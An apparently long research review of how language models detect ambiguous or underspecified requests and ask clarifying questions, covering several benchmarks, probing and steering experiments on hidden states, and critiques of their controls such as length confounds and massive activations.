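The benchmark also tested whether models could identify what a request was missing and ask about it. People judged only about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 unhelpful questions from each category. In the four categories with a missing detail, about 52% of these questions were about the wrong aspect of the request, so ChatGPT had asked a question, as instructed, without identifying what was missing.

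### Counting the missing facts

CLAMBER's models are now several generations old, but Huang and colleagues tested newer ones on MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Each problem has a clear question but leaves out facts needed to answer it, so the problems are underspecified rather than ambiguous. The number of missing facts, k, is the fewest facts that would be enough to determine the answer, whatever their values turned out to be.

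One mathematics problem from Huang and colleagues has these equations:

TF = 3 × C

TW = 6 × C

F3 = TF − F1 − F2

The model is also given F2 = 25, W1 = 10 and W2 = 40, and has to find F3. Substituting F2 gives F3 = 3C − F1 − 25, so the model needs both C and F1, and k is 2. W1 and W2 are irrelevant. A model that asks only for F1 and is told that it is 20 still has F3 = 3C − 45, which it can't solve without C.

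For the counting test, Huang and colleagues used 600 logic puzzles about a person named Alice. Each puzzle gave the model a list of rules (for example, that anyone plain and proud is smart), some facts about Alice, and a yes-or-no question about her. The model had to say whether it could answer with certainty. If it couldn't, it had to say how many more facts it needed, from one to four, or that it was unsure of the number. The puzzles were missing one, two or three facts, with 200 puzzles of each kind.

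The models called only 0.6% of the puzzles complete, but they were poor at counting the missing facts. On average across the 17 model configurations in the published results, they gave the right number for 81% of the puzzles with one missing fact, 42% with two and 24% with three. When two facts were missing, the models could guess too low or too high by the same amount, but they guessed too low more than four times as often. Huang and colleagues conclude that models notice when information is insufficient but underestimate how much they need.

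The test doesn't establish that models notice when a puzzle is incomplete. It included no complete puzzles, so it didn't measure how often models wrongly call a complete one incomplete. As with GPT-4o's hit rate on AmbigQA, the low miss rate may partly reflect a tendency to call everything incomplete.

The finding that models underestimate k is better supported, but the prompt may have contributed to it. Models had to give the minimum number of attributes "that must be known to answer definitively", and the prompt didn't specify that k is the number needed in the worst case. The difference can be large. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an animal that swims could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers), but if it has gills, that fact alone identifies the shark. A model that counted the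 facts needed in a lucky case would seem to underestimate k.

### Choosing which facts to request

Huang and colleagues also had models name the missing facts in the logic puzzles. When the models could choose up to four facts, none named exactly the right set in more than 40% of the puzzles with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. GPT-5 then chose correctly in 58.5% of the puzzles with one missing fact and 16.5% of those with three. The models tested with complete information solved about 80% or more of the puzzles, so the logic was not the main obstacle.

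These scores come from a deliberately hard version of the task. Almost all the puzzles (96.8%) had more than one minimal set of facts that would settle them, and those with three missing facts averaged about ten. The researchers kept one set per puzzle as the right answer and prohibited questions about the others. The sets they kept required longer chains of deduction than alternatives drawn at random. Any sufficient set would be fine for a user, so the scores probably understate how often models could find a useful question.

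### Asking one question at a time

In the sequential task, the model asked for one fact per turn, received its value, and decided whether to ask again or answer. Huang and colleagues recorded whether the answer was right and whether the gathered facts were enough to settle it. These can differ because a model can guess correctly. With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash gathered enough facts in 40.5% of dialogues but answered correctly in 67.5%. A model that always answered correctly when it had enough facts and tossed a coin otherwise would have been right in about 70%.

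The table compares the counting and sequential results for six of the models. The last two columns are shares of all dialogues with three missing facts.

| Model | Right count, one fact missing (%) | Right count, three missing (%) | Gathered enough (%) | Gathered enough and kept asking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.5 | 25.5 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 18.5 | 85.8 | 79.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 91.5 | 27.5 | 81.8 | 73.3 |
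| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 15.5 | 75.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.0 | 12.5 | 56.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 72.0 | 40.5 | 27.5 | 23.3 |

Models that were better at counting the missing facts were not necessarily better at gathering enough information before answering. Qwen3-30B gave the right count most often when three facts were missing, but usually answered too early. GPT-5 usually undercounted, but kept asking until it had what it needed. Some of the weaker models' failures also came from stopping too soon. When the researchers rejected any answer given before the model had asked three questions, Qwen3-30B gathered enough information in 53.2% of dialogues, up from 27.5%, while GPT-5-mini barely changed.

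The last column is the study's closest equivalent to a false-alarm rate on these puzzles. The six models asked another question in 84% to 92% of the dialogues in which they had gathered enough facts to solve the puzzle, even though the puzzle was by then complete. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models that the initial facts were insufficient and that they should not guess, and there was no penalty for extra questions. The models may also have needed more facts to work out an answer that the rules already determined.

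On the mathematics problems, where the prompt had no such warning, GPT-5-mini distinguished incomplete problems from complete ones almost perfectly. With one to four quantities missing, it gathered enough information in at least 99.8% of the problems and asked an unnecessary question in at most 0.4%. The prompt listed the quantities it could ask about, which made the missing ones easier to find, but a model that couldn't tell whether it had enough information would not stop asking so accurately. Qwen3-30B did much worse on the harder problems. With one quantity missing, it gathered enough information in only 46.3% of cases and answered the rest without it.

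Identifying the missing facts can also depend on knowledge of the subject. In the medical problems, which follow diagnostic decision trees, GPT-5-mini reached the right recommendation in 55.7% of cases with three missing findings. With access to all 59 trees, it did so in 88.4%. Without them, it could recognize that a diagnosis was uncertain but fail to identify which examination would settle the question.

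### What noticing a gap amounts to

For models with visible reasoning, Huang and colleagues examined what each model wrote before its first question in the logic puzzles. General remarks that more information was needed had almost no association with whether a model eventually gathered enough. Models were more likely to gather enough when a larger share of the facts they considered asking about were actually missing. An increase of one standard deviation in this share was associated with about 1.7 times the odds, after adjusting for the model and the difficulty of the puzzle. The prompt had already told the models that information was missing, so the general remarks may only have repeated the prompt.

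In one puzzle, Qwen3-4B had to find out whether Alice was thoughtless. It needed to know whether she was weary and whether she was straightforward. Its reasoning mentioned both traits, but it first asked whether she was exuberant, which didn't help, and only then whether she was straightforward. The model had recognized that information was missing and partly identified what it needed.

A model can also fail earlier, by correctly judging a request ambiguous without identifying what is unclear, much as a person can see that a bug report is incomplete without knowing what it lacks. For example, a model might call "Who played Annie?" ambiguous because most short questions about films are, without any information about the different versions. It could then only ask something vague like "Could you clarify?"

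Su and Cardie claim that models recognize ambiguity but don't show it. Correct verdicts on whether a request is ambiguous aren't enough to support this claim, because a model might notice ambiguity without being able to locate it. Training that rewarded clarifying questions might then only make the model ask vague questions more often. Incentives can explain why a model doesn't ask a useful question only if it is able to produce one.

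### Shortened bug reports

Ambig-SWE tests whether agents ask questions when a software task is incomplete. The complete tasks are 500 real GitHub bug reports that human annotators had judged detailed enough to work from. The incomplete tasks are shortened versions of these reports, written by GPT-4o. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave six models either the full or the shortened report and recorded whether the model asked the user anything in the first three turns. They counted questions about full reports as false alarms.

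The models almost never asked clarifying questions when the prompt didn't mention asking. The table shows how often they asked with a neutral prompt, which said they could ask if anything was unclear, and with a strong prompt, which said asking was critical to success.

| Model | Shortened report, neutral prompt (%) | Full report, neutral prompt (%) | Shortened report, strong prompt (%) | Full report, strong prompt (%) |
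|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama most clearly lacked the ability to tell full reports from shortened ones, since it asked about both equally often with either prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished them well, and its rates with the strong prompt correspond to a d' of about 2.8. The best result for verdicts on AmbigQA without retrieved passages was 0.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a d' of 0.63 on that AmbigQA test but reached about 2.0 here with a prompt of intermediate strength, so the same model can recognize one kind of gap poorly and another well.

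The shortened reports were easy to recognize, however, because GPT-4o removed more code and error messages than real users leave out. An agent could therefore do well by asking whenever a report was short. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of kitchen tasks for robots, comes closer to isolating the missing detail. It pairs each of 1,000 ambiguous instructions with a clear one set in the same kitchen. In one pair, the only difference is whether the robot is told to pour coffee into "a mug" or "a ceramic mug", and the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. Ivanova and colleagues tested five methods of deciding when to ask for help, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, and found the dataset challenging for all five.

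How often a model asks questions doesn't reliably show whether it recognizes incomplete requests. Qwen 3 Coder never asked when asking was optional, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask, it asked about six questions per task and obtained slightly more new information than any other model, as measured by how far the answers changed a numerical representation of the task. It could ask informative questions, but the results don't show whether it had noticed that the reports were incomplete when it didn't ask.

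With the strong prompt, Llama asked almost every time, but its questions were often too general to help, such as whether there were "any existing workarounds". Deepseek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user would probably not know. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, so with fewer questions they got nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder.

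### Gaps that the request does not show

Tests from September and October 2026 suggest that agents still miss gaps that are hard to see in the request. *RPCBench* (2026) tests language models that recommend products or other items. On average, the models detected a problem in 76.8% of requests that relied on something the available data didn't support, but in only 10.0% of underspecified requests. When a request left out a preference, the models usually acted as if the user didn't have one.

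*AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. When the goal was affected, the completion rate fell by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to request information. When a constraint was affected, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the rate of compliance with constraints fell by 73.0 points. An agent can't start without a goal, but a task with a constraint removed may look complete. If nothing in the request shows that a constraint is missing, poor compliance is weak evidence that the agent can't recognize incomplete requests.

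Deep research agents may notice the more serious gaps. In the study by Wen and colleagues, answer quality fell further, in three of four conditions, when agents recognized a gap and stated an assumption than when they showed no sign of noticing. They suggest that the unnoticed gaps were often mild enough for the agent to guess what the user meant, while the noticed ones left more doubt. Stating an assumption is unlikely to make an answer worse. But agents also missed gaps that mattered, and users would have had trouble telling from the citations. For the two agents whose citations the researchers checked, the sources supported the answers about as well as for complete questions, even when the answers no longer addressed what the user wanted to know.

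## What hidden states reveal about ambiguity

The verdicts that Su and Cardie collected barely separated AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from its clear ones, but the models might still represent the difference internally. Researchers look for it in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it processes a text. If a model's hidden states separate ambiguous from clear requests while it is simply answering, then it has the information it needs to ask, and something else keeps it from asking.

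### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer gives every token a new hidden state. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a question is ambiguous, from these numbers. Training one takes four steps:

1. Run the model on questions labeled ambiguous or clear, and save the hidden states from one layer.
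2. Reduce each question to a single vector h, either by averaging over its tokens or by taking only the last token's hidden state.
3. Fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b). It multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for ambiguous questions and low for clear ones.
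4. Test the probe on questions that it did not see in training.

The last step is essential because a logistic regression with 4,096 weights and only 800 training questions can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even when the labels are random.

A probe's high score on new questions shows that a weighted sum of the model's hidden states predicts the label, but not that the model uses this information. Hidden states record a lot about a text, including its words, so a probe could probably detect whether a question mentions a month even if that never affects the reply. The probe may also predict the label from something that correlates with ambiguity. If the ambiguous questions in a dataset are shorter than the clear ones, a probe that measures length will score well.

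Researchers check for such shortcuts by giving the same task to a classifier that uses only surface features of the text, such as its length or word counts. To test whether the model uses the information, they can steer it by adding a chosen vector to its hidden states while it runs, then observe how its replies change.

### One to three "ambiguity neurons"

The strongest claim that models represent ambiguity comes from *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, by Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025). This is a different group from the one that made CLAMBER. They probed instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. The ambiguous questions came from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on the time or place. Each clear question was a rewrite of an ambiguous one. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game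 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?"

Probes trained on the hidden states of layer 14, averaged over all tokens, distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with 91% to 97% accuracy. Each probe was trained on 400 questions of each kind and tested on 1,000 of each. When the same models were asked directly whether questions in AmbigQA were ambiguous, with CLAM's prompt and labeled examples, their accuracy was between 49% and 60%.

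They then examined which numbers in the hidden state, which they call neurons, the probes relied on. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, added random noise to the top few, and recorded how far the probe's accuracy fell. By this test, one neuron mattered most in Mistral, one in Gemma, and three in Llama. The same neurons mattered most for both datasets. New probes trained on only these neurons were just 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the full probes, which used thousands more.

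The table shows the results for AmbigQA, including the steering experiment described below.

| Model | Full probe, accuracy (%) | Neuron-only probe, accuracy (%) | Explicit verdict, accuracy (%) | Abstention after steering the neurons (%) | Abstention after steering the whole vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.3 | 90.3 | 53.0 | 18.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.7 | 88.6 | 60.3 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
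| Gemma 7B | 95.3 | 92.0 | 49.3 | 13.2 | 53.6 |

Taken at face value, these results support Su and Cardie's claim better than their own data do. Mistral's verdicts are close to chance, yet a probe on its hidden states classifies 93% of the questions correctly. But the noise test only shows which neurons the probe depends on, not whether the model itself uses them, because the researchers added the noise to the averaged vector after the model had computed it.

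### Ambiguity or length?

The clear questions in this experiment are rewrites that add a missing detail, so they are usually longer and more specific than the ambiguous ones. A probe could do well just by detecting length or specific wording. Zhang and colleagues compared their probes with prompting and with a method based on the model's uncertainty, but not with a classifier given only the text.

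The signal also appears early enough to suggest a shortcut. Probe accuracy rose quickly and leveled off before layer 5 in all three models, and Gemma's single neuron passed 90% by layer 2. Many of AmbigQA's ambiguities depend on facts, such as the two release dates of the Harry Potter film. A model is unlikely to have retrieved and compared those facts within two layers, whereas length and wording are available almost immediately.

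Some of the "ambiguity neurons" are also known for taking extremely large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few positions in the hidden state take values sometimes 10,000 times larger than the typical one. These values stay nearly the same whatever the text is about, and they occur at only a few tokens, usually including the first. In Mistral 7B the position is number 2070, which is also the only "ambiguity neuron" that Zhang and colleagues found in a later version of that model. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Mind the Spike* (2026) lists positions 788 and 1384, which are two of its three "ambiguity neurons". The hidden state has 4,096 positions in each model, so this overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

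Averaging such a value over all the tokens would turn it into a measure of the question's length. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 at some position and the other tokens have values near zero. The average is then about 100 for a question of 10 tokens and about 71 for one of 14. Given only this average, a probe could separate short questions from long ones, and so most of the originals from most of their rewrites.

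This explanation is inferred from separate papers, none of which tests it, but other findings about massive activations fit it well. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.77% of the items in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary produced the large values when placed at the start of a text, regardless of meaning. The values first appeared in the model's second layer, which would explain why the probes succeed so early. In Mistral 7B, the large values can also occur at punctuation marks and words like "of", which would make the average a less exact measure of length. However, *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports that when the text begins with the special start token, the large value occurs at that token and no longer at the first punctuation mark.

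Length may not explain everything. Some ambiguous questions are longer than the rewrites of other questions, so length alone might not reach 90%. The overlap also doesn't include Gemma's neuron or Llama's third neuron. Training a classifier on token count alone would be a quick check, as would repeating the probes on the last token's hidden state, where there is no average for length to affect.

As evidence that their probes detect ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues report that probes trained on AmbigQA also worked on SituatedQA, and vice versa. But both datasets create clear questions by adding words to ambiguous ones, so a probe that measured length would transfer too.

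They also ran the neuron-only probes on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, whose trivia questions are mostly clear. The probes classified only 1.5% to 11.3% of them as ambiguous. This is evidence against the probes relying on the style of AmbigQA's annotators, since the TriviaQA questions are not rewrites. But trivia questions tend to be long and detailed, so a probe that only detected length would also label most of them clear. Short clear questions, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", would be a harder test.

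AmbigQA's original clear questions offer another test, because nobody lengthened them to remove ambiguity. BERT, which saw only the text, was poor at separating them from the ambiguous ones. A probe that scored above 90% on this comparison would be much stronger evidence, but Zhang and colleagues used only the rewrites as clear questions.

### What the steering changed

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the replies. From each dataset, they took 500 ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly, and added a steering vector to the model's hidden states. When they changed only the one to three neurons, the abstention rate on AmbigQA rose from 0% to 13.2% for Gemma, 18.0% for Mistral and 52.0% for Llama. Changing the whole hidden state raised it to between 53.6% and 68.8%. When they reversed the steering vector and again changed only the neurons, the models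 directly answered between 17% and 56% of the ambiguous questions on which they had originally abstained.

The vector may represent abstaining rather than recognizing ambiguity. The researchers constructed it by comparing 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with 100 clear questions that it had answered. They also added a suffix to each prompt to reinforce the intended style of response. The two groups therefore differed in ambiguity, in how the model responded, and in how the suffix encouraged it to respond, so a vector that represented only declining to answer would produce the same result.

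"Abstention" also covers more than asking the user to clarify. The judge model accepted refusals for lack of information too, and its instructions gave "I do not have real-time information" as an example. After steering, Gemma answered a question about Iraq's current prime minister by writing that it had no access to real-time information. That reply doesn't mention a second reading, and the question arguably has only one. Llama, asked for the most viewed video on YouTube, wrote that it couldn't search for a specific video. None of the three steered replies printed in the paper asks the user a question.

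The starting rate of 0% may also make the effect look larger than it is. The researchers had selected questions that the model answered, but it may have nearly refused some of them, so that any disturbance would make it refuse. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how often this happens, but the paper compares the neurons only with larger sets of neurons chosen by the same probe. It also doesn't report how often a steered model refuses clear questions.

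Steering could well disturb the model, because models depend heavily on their massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of setting these activations to zero in the same pre-instruction-training version of Mistral 7B. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5 to about 26 million. Fixing the activations at their average instead left perplexity unchanged. Steering is gentler than zeroing, and the steered models still wrote fluent replies, but changing these neurons can affect a reply in ways unrelated to ambiguity.

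### A direction for unanswerable questions

A related study by Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, shows more directly how a vector can control abstention without controlling recognition. They gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. The unanswerable questions lacked an answer in the passage but were not ambiguous, and the prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" to them.

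They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, instead of training a classifier. Doing this at every layer and at several token positions just before the reply gave them many candidate directions. They added each direction to the model's hidden states and kept the one that most increased the probability of a reply beginning with "unanswerable". To classify a new question, they measured how far its hidden state pointed in that direction.

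On the dataset used to find it, the direction caught an average of 82% to 84% of the unanswerable questions, slightly fewer than the 86% to 87% caught by an ordinary probe. On other datasets, the share caught fell by an average of 30.2% for the probe but only 7.4% for the direction. The probe had probably learned features specific to one dataset. Selecting the direction by its effect on the reply may have filtered out features that don't influence what the model does. The selected directions came from layers near the middle of the models, well after the layers where Zhang and colleagues' probes had leveled off.

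The directions also worked on questions that nobody can answer with certainty, such as philosophical ones, with F1 scores of 71% to 79% after the researchers adjusted the threshold. Scores were lower, at 59% to 62%, on questions with false premises. These results suggest that the representations of different reasons for not answering partly overlap, but they don't show whether ambiguity is one of those reasons.

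At the highest strength tested, steering along the direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. If steering had made the models better at noticing missing answers, they should have rarely abstained on the answerable questions. The direction seems to control whether the model declines, regardless of what the passage contains. Zhang and colleagues' results could have the same explanation, and their steering test cannot rule this out because it included no clear questions.

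*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains why a coming refusal is easier to detect in hidden states than a fact about the question. The hidden states must encode whether the model will refuse, because they produce the refusal, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world. In that study, hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt. Ambiguity is more like correctness in this respect, since whether "Who played Annie?" has several answers depends on how many versions were made. A probe that predicts refusal may therefore not be detecting the ambiguity that should have caused it.

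### Missing quantities in mathematics problems

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that models register missing information in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They trained probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token in six newer models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Their datasets covered three reasons why a question can't be answered: a mathematics problem lacks a quantity, a passage lacks the answer, or nobody knows the answer. The mathematics problems are underspecified requests, but none of the datasets tests ambiguous wording.

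AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random unanswerable question a higher score than a random answerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on either of two sets of mathematics problems had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.97 on the other set, for all six models. Probes for missing answers also transferred between two sets of passages, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90.

In one of the mathematics sets, each unanswerable problem is an answerable one with a minimal edit, so the two versions share almost all their words. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.24 on this set. It probably fell below chance because its training data often included one version of a problem, and it then assigned the same label to the other version, which has the opposite label. It scored 0.48 on one of the passage sets, which also consists of near-identical pairs. The probes scored far higher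 on both sets, so they must have used information that word counts miss. Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacks this word-count control.

Results on questions that nobody can answer show why such a control is needed. Probes reached about 0.995 on a set that includes questions like "Did we invent math or discover it?" But the answerable questions in that set came from ordinary trivia datasets, and a word-count classifier scored 0.94. When trained on either this set or a second set of unanswerable questions and tested on the other, the same classifier scored 0.89 to 0.91. Word counts can therefore transfer well between datasets built the same way, so transfer between AmbigQA and SituatedQA is weak evidence.

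Kamiński and colleagues couldn't determine whether the three kinds of unanswerable question share one representation. Transfer between mathematics and passages ranged from 0.17 to 0.94, depending on the model, the layer and the pair of datasets. They also say their results show only what a probe can read from the hidden states. They planned a steering experiment to test whether the models use the signal, but did not run it.

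### When the details arrive one at a time

Users often supply details over several messages, so Kamiński and colleagues also tested whether a probe can tell when a conversation contains enough information. They built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. In one, the user says that they made six trays of muffins, that each tray holds 12, that each muffin sells for $2, and that a quarter of the muffins go to charity. The conversation is underspecified until the user has given every detail needed to calculate the earnings.

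The probes trained on single questions failed on multi-turn conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested. A score well below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate incomplete conversations as more complete than finished ones. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes judged too early that the user had said enough, by one to two turns on average. A signal that detects a missing quantity in a mathematics problem stated all at once evidently doesn't track what is still missing as a user adds details.

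New probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93. But later turns are more likely to be complete, and a probe-free prediction based only on a turn's position in the conversation matched the label equally well. When the researchers compared only conversations at the same turn, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a word-count classifier that read the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states contain information that is also available in the words, so the probe results don't show that the model has done more than read them.

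### Letting the probe decide when to ask

Even a probe that reads surface features could be useful if it makes a model ask at the right time. Kamiński and colleagues tested this by using the conversation-trained probes to determine at each turn whether the model should answer. When a probe classified a conversation as incomplete, they added an instruction for the model to ask one question about the most important missing detail. A simulated user replied with a detail from the script if one fitted the question.

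In the muffin conversation, the probe made Qwen3.5-9B ask how many muffins each tray held and then how much each one cost. At the third turn, the probe wrongly classified the conversation as complete, and the model answered $144. The user then mentioned the donation, and the model corrected its answer to $108.

The table shows the share of conversations that ended in a correct result. For comparison, the researchers triggered questions using the true labels or at random turns. They also tried prompting the model, without a probe, either to ask when unsure or to restate everything the user had said and then give its final answer.

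| What controlled the replies | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | Granite 4.1 8B (%) | Gemma 4 12B (%) | Ministral 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Prompt to restate the details | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Probe | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| True labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Random turns | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |

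In every model, the probe was much better than random timing at triggering questions on underspecified turns. Between 74% and 88% of the turns where it triggered a question were underspecified, compared with 55% to 58% for random timing. But better timing didn't reliably improve the final result. Compared with the model alone, the probe helped Granite and Gemma, hurt Qwen, and made no clear difference for Ministral. Restating the details did at least as well as the probe in all four models, and clearly better in Qwen and Granite.

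More accurate detection would not have helped much. Using the true labels to decide when to ask raised success by at most about eight points over the probe, and Qwen still did worse than with no intervention. Premature answers also did little harm, because the models usually corrected them once the remaining details arrived, as Qwen did with the muffins. Real users may accept the first answer and never supply the missing detail, so asking early is probably more valuable in real use than in these conversations.

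The best trigger made the model keep asking until the user had nothing left to reveal. It raised success to between 72% and 92%, but it requires knowing how many details remain, which is impossible outside an experiment. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is mostly how models use the clarifications they receive.

The outcome was similar on single questions, where the probe could only make the model decline. These probes, tested on a kind of question they had not been trained on, raised the share of correct behavior by 15 to 21 points over the model alone, but a one-line instruction to abstain did 5 to 9 points better than the probes. One reason is that the probes' thresholds did not carry over to new kinds of questions. In two models, the probe rejected 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the questions about passages, although it usually ranked the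 questions within each set better than chance. A probe can therefore separate two groups and still need a new threshold for each kind of request.

### A test for ambiguity itself

The evidence is therefore good for missing quantities in math problems but weak for ambiguous questions. A better experiment on ambiguity would need pairs of questions that differ almost only in how ambiguous they are.

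Regneri and colleagues controlled for wording on a small scale when they studied the invented word "structalade". They compared "This is another structalade, like the other one" with a sentence that ends in "the other marmelade". Both have the same number of words, but only the second settles the meaning. Ordinary questions can be matched in the same way. "Who played Annie in the 1999 version?" is clear, while "Who played Annie in the screen version?" is just as long but ambiguous. Some ambiguous questions should also contain a year, as in SituatedQA's "Who was the president in 1989?", so that the probe can't classify questions as clear just because they contain one.

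An even stricter test would use questions whose wording doesn't show whether they are ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" and "Who played Neo?" have the same form, but several actresses have played Annie, while Keanu Reeves plays Neo in every *Matrix* film. A model could tell the two questions apart only by knowing the films. The researchers would have to train and test the probe on different characters. They would also have to match the characters with one actor to those with several by age and fame, since older stories have more remakes. Finally, they would have to check that the model can name more than one actress who played Annie. If it can't, a failed probe shows only that the model lacks the knowledge.

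The text-only comparisons should include length, word counts and a stronger predictor, such as a fine-tuned language model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model's eventual answer would be correct before the model had stated one. Hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-based classifier and 0.515 for simple surface features. The paper also tested a fine-tuned language model on the visible text, and concluded that hidden states do not outperform every text-based predictor across different questions. If a fine-tuned model outperformed the hidden states at detecting ambiguity, that would not prove that the probed model fails to represent it, because the fine-tuned model may also have learned about the films. The evidence for such a representation would be much weaker if a token count outperformed the hidden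 states.

The hidden states should come from a model that has been asked only to answer. Lavi and colleagues' prompt told the models to watch for unanswerable questions, which may have led them to compute something they otherwise would not. If a probe detected the ambiguity in the Annie and Neo questions without such a prompt, and the simple text classifiers failed to, the hidden states would encode ambiguity while the model answers. If the probe failed although the model had learned about the different versions, there might be no recognition for training to suppress.

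A steering test would then have to separate recognition from behavior. Researchers could build the vector from ambiguous and clear questions that the model answered directly, so that its behavior is the same for both groups. They could then apply the vector to new questions of both kinds, with a random vector of the same size as a control. A vector that carries recognition should make the model ask about Annie or list the different actresses, without making it decline to say who played Neo.

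## Why recognition might not reach the reply

A model might be able to recognize that a request is ambiguous and still answer it, because answering doesn't use that ability. Similarly, people reading for the story miss a doubled word that they would catch while proofreading. This explanation doesn't assume that training rewarded the model for keeping quiet about the ambiguity.

Researchers who think recognition can fail to reach the reply describe the problem differently. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to models writing one token after another, with no separate step for deciding whether to check a question or answer it. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) calls it a routing failure, in which the hidden states contain a signal that no valid answer exists, but the signal doesn't reach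 whatever makes the model decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model stays biased towards answering even when it has noticed the flaw. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) describes a faulty gate between judgment and action.

Nearly all the evidence in these studies comes from questions that are flawed, impossible or about an unknowable future. The right reply to most of these is an objection or a refusal, and a clarifying question would often be useless. Applying the results to an ambiguous question such as "Who played Annie?" therefore requires a further argument.

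### Faulty science questions

Ahn and colleagues collected FaultyScience, a set of more than 15,000 science questions containing errors, from about 100 students. For the test they used 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged unsolvable or ill-posed. One question gives a classifier's accuracy (95%), precision (90%) and recall (85%) on balanced data and asks for its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The three figures can't all be right, because the precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%. GPT-4 calculated the F1 score without comment. When asked whether the question had a problem, it replied that the figures were incompatible.

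Four models received each question in three ways: with no hint, with a request to say so if a problem prevented a valid answer, and with a direct question about whether such a problem existed.

| Model | No hint (%) | Hint (%) | Asked to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

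Qwen flagged 95.0% of the faulty questions when asked to judge them, but the test contained no sound questions, and Ahn and colleagues report no verdicts on any. Its false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, as is GPT-4o's for its 80% hit rate on AmbigQA. Qwen's d' would be about 2.5 if it also flagged 20% of sound questions, but only 0.8 if it flagged 80% of them. Some of the 84-point gap between judging and answering could therefore come from a tendency to call questions faulty when asked to judge them.

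Recognition and replies were also judged by different standards. In the answering condition, a reply had to point out the fault and avoid giving a substantive answer based on a corrected version of the question. A model that noticed the fault, openly corrected it and answered would fail.

The hint explicitly allowed the models to object, but Qwen objected to fewer than half of the questions. Either permission isn't enough to make a model check a question, or the 95% figure overstates what Qwen can recognize.

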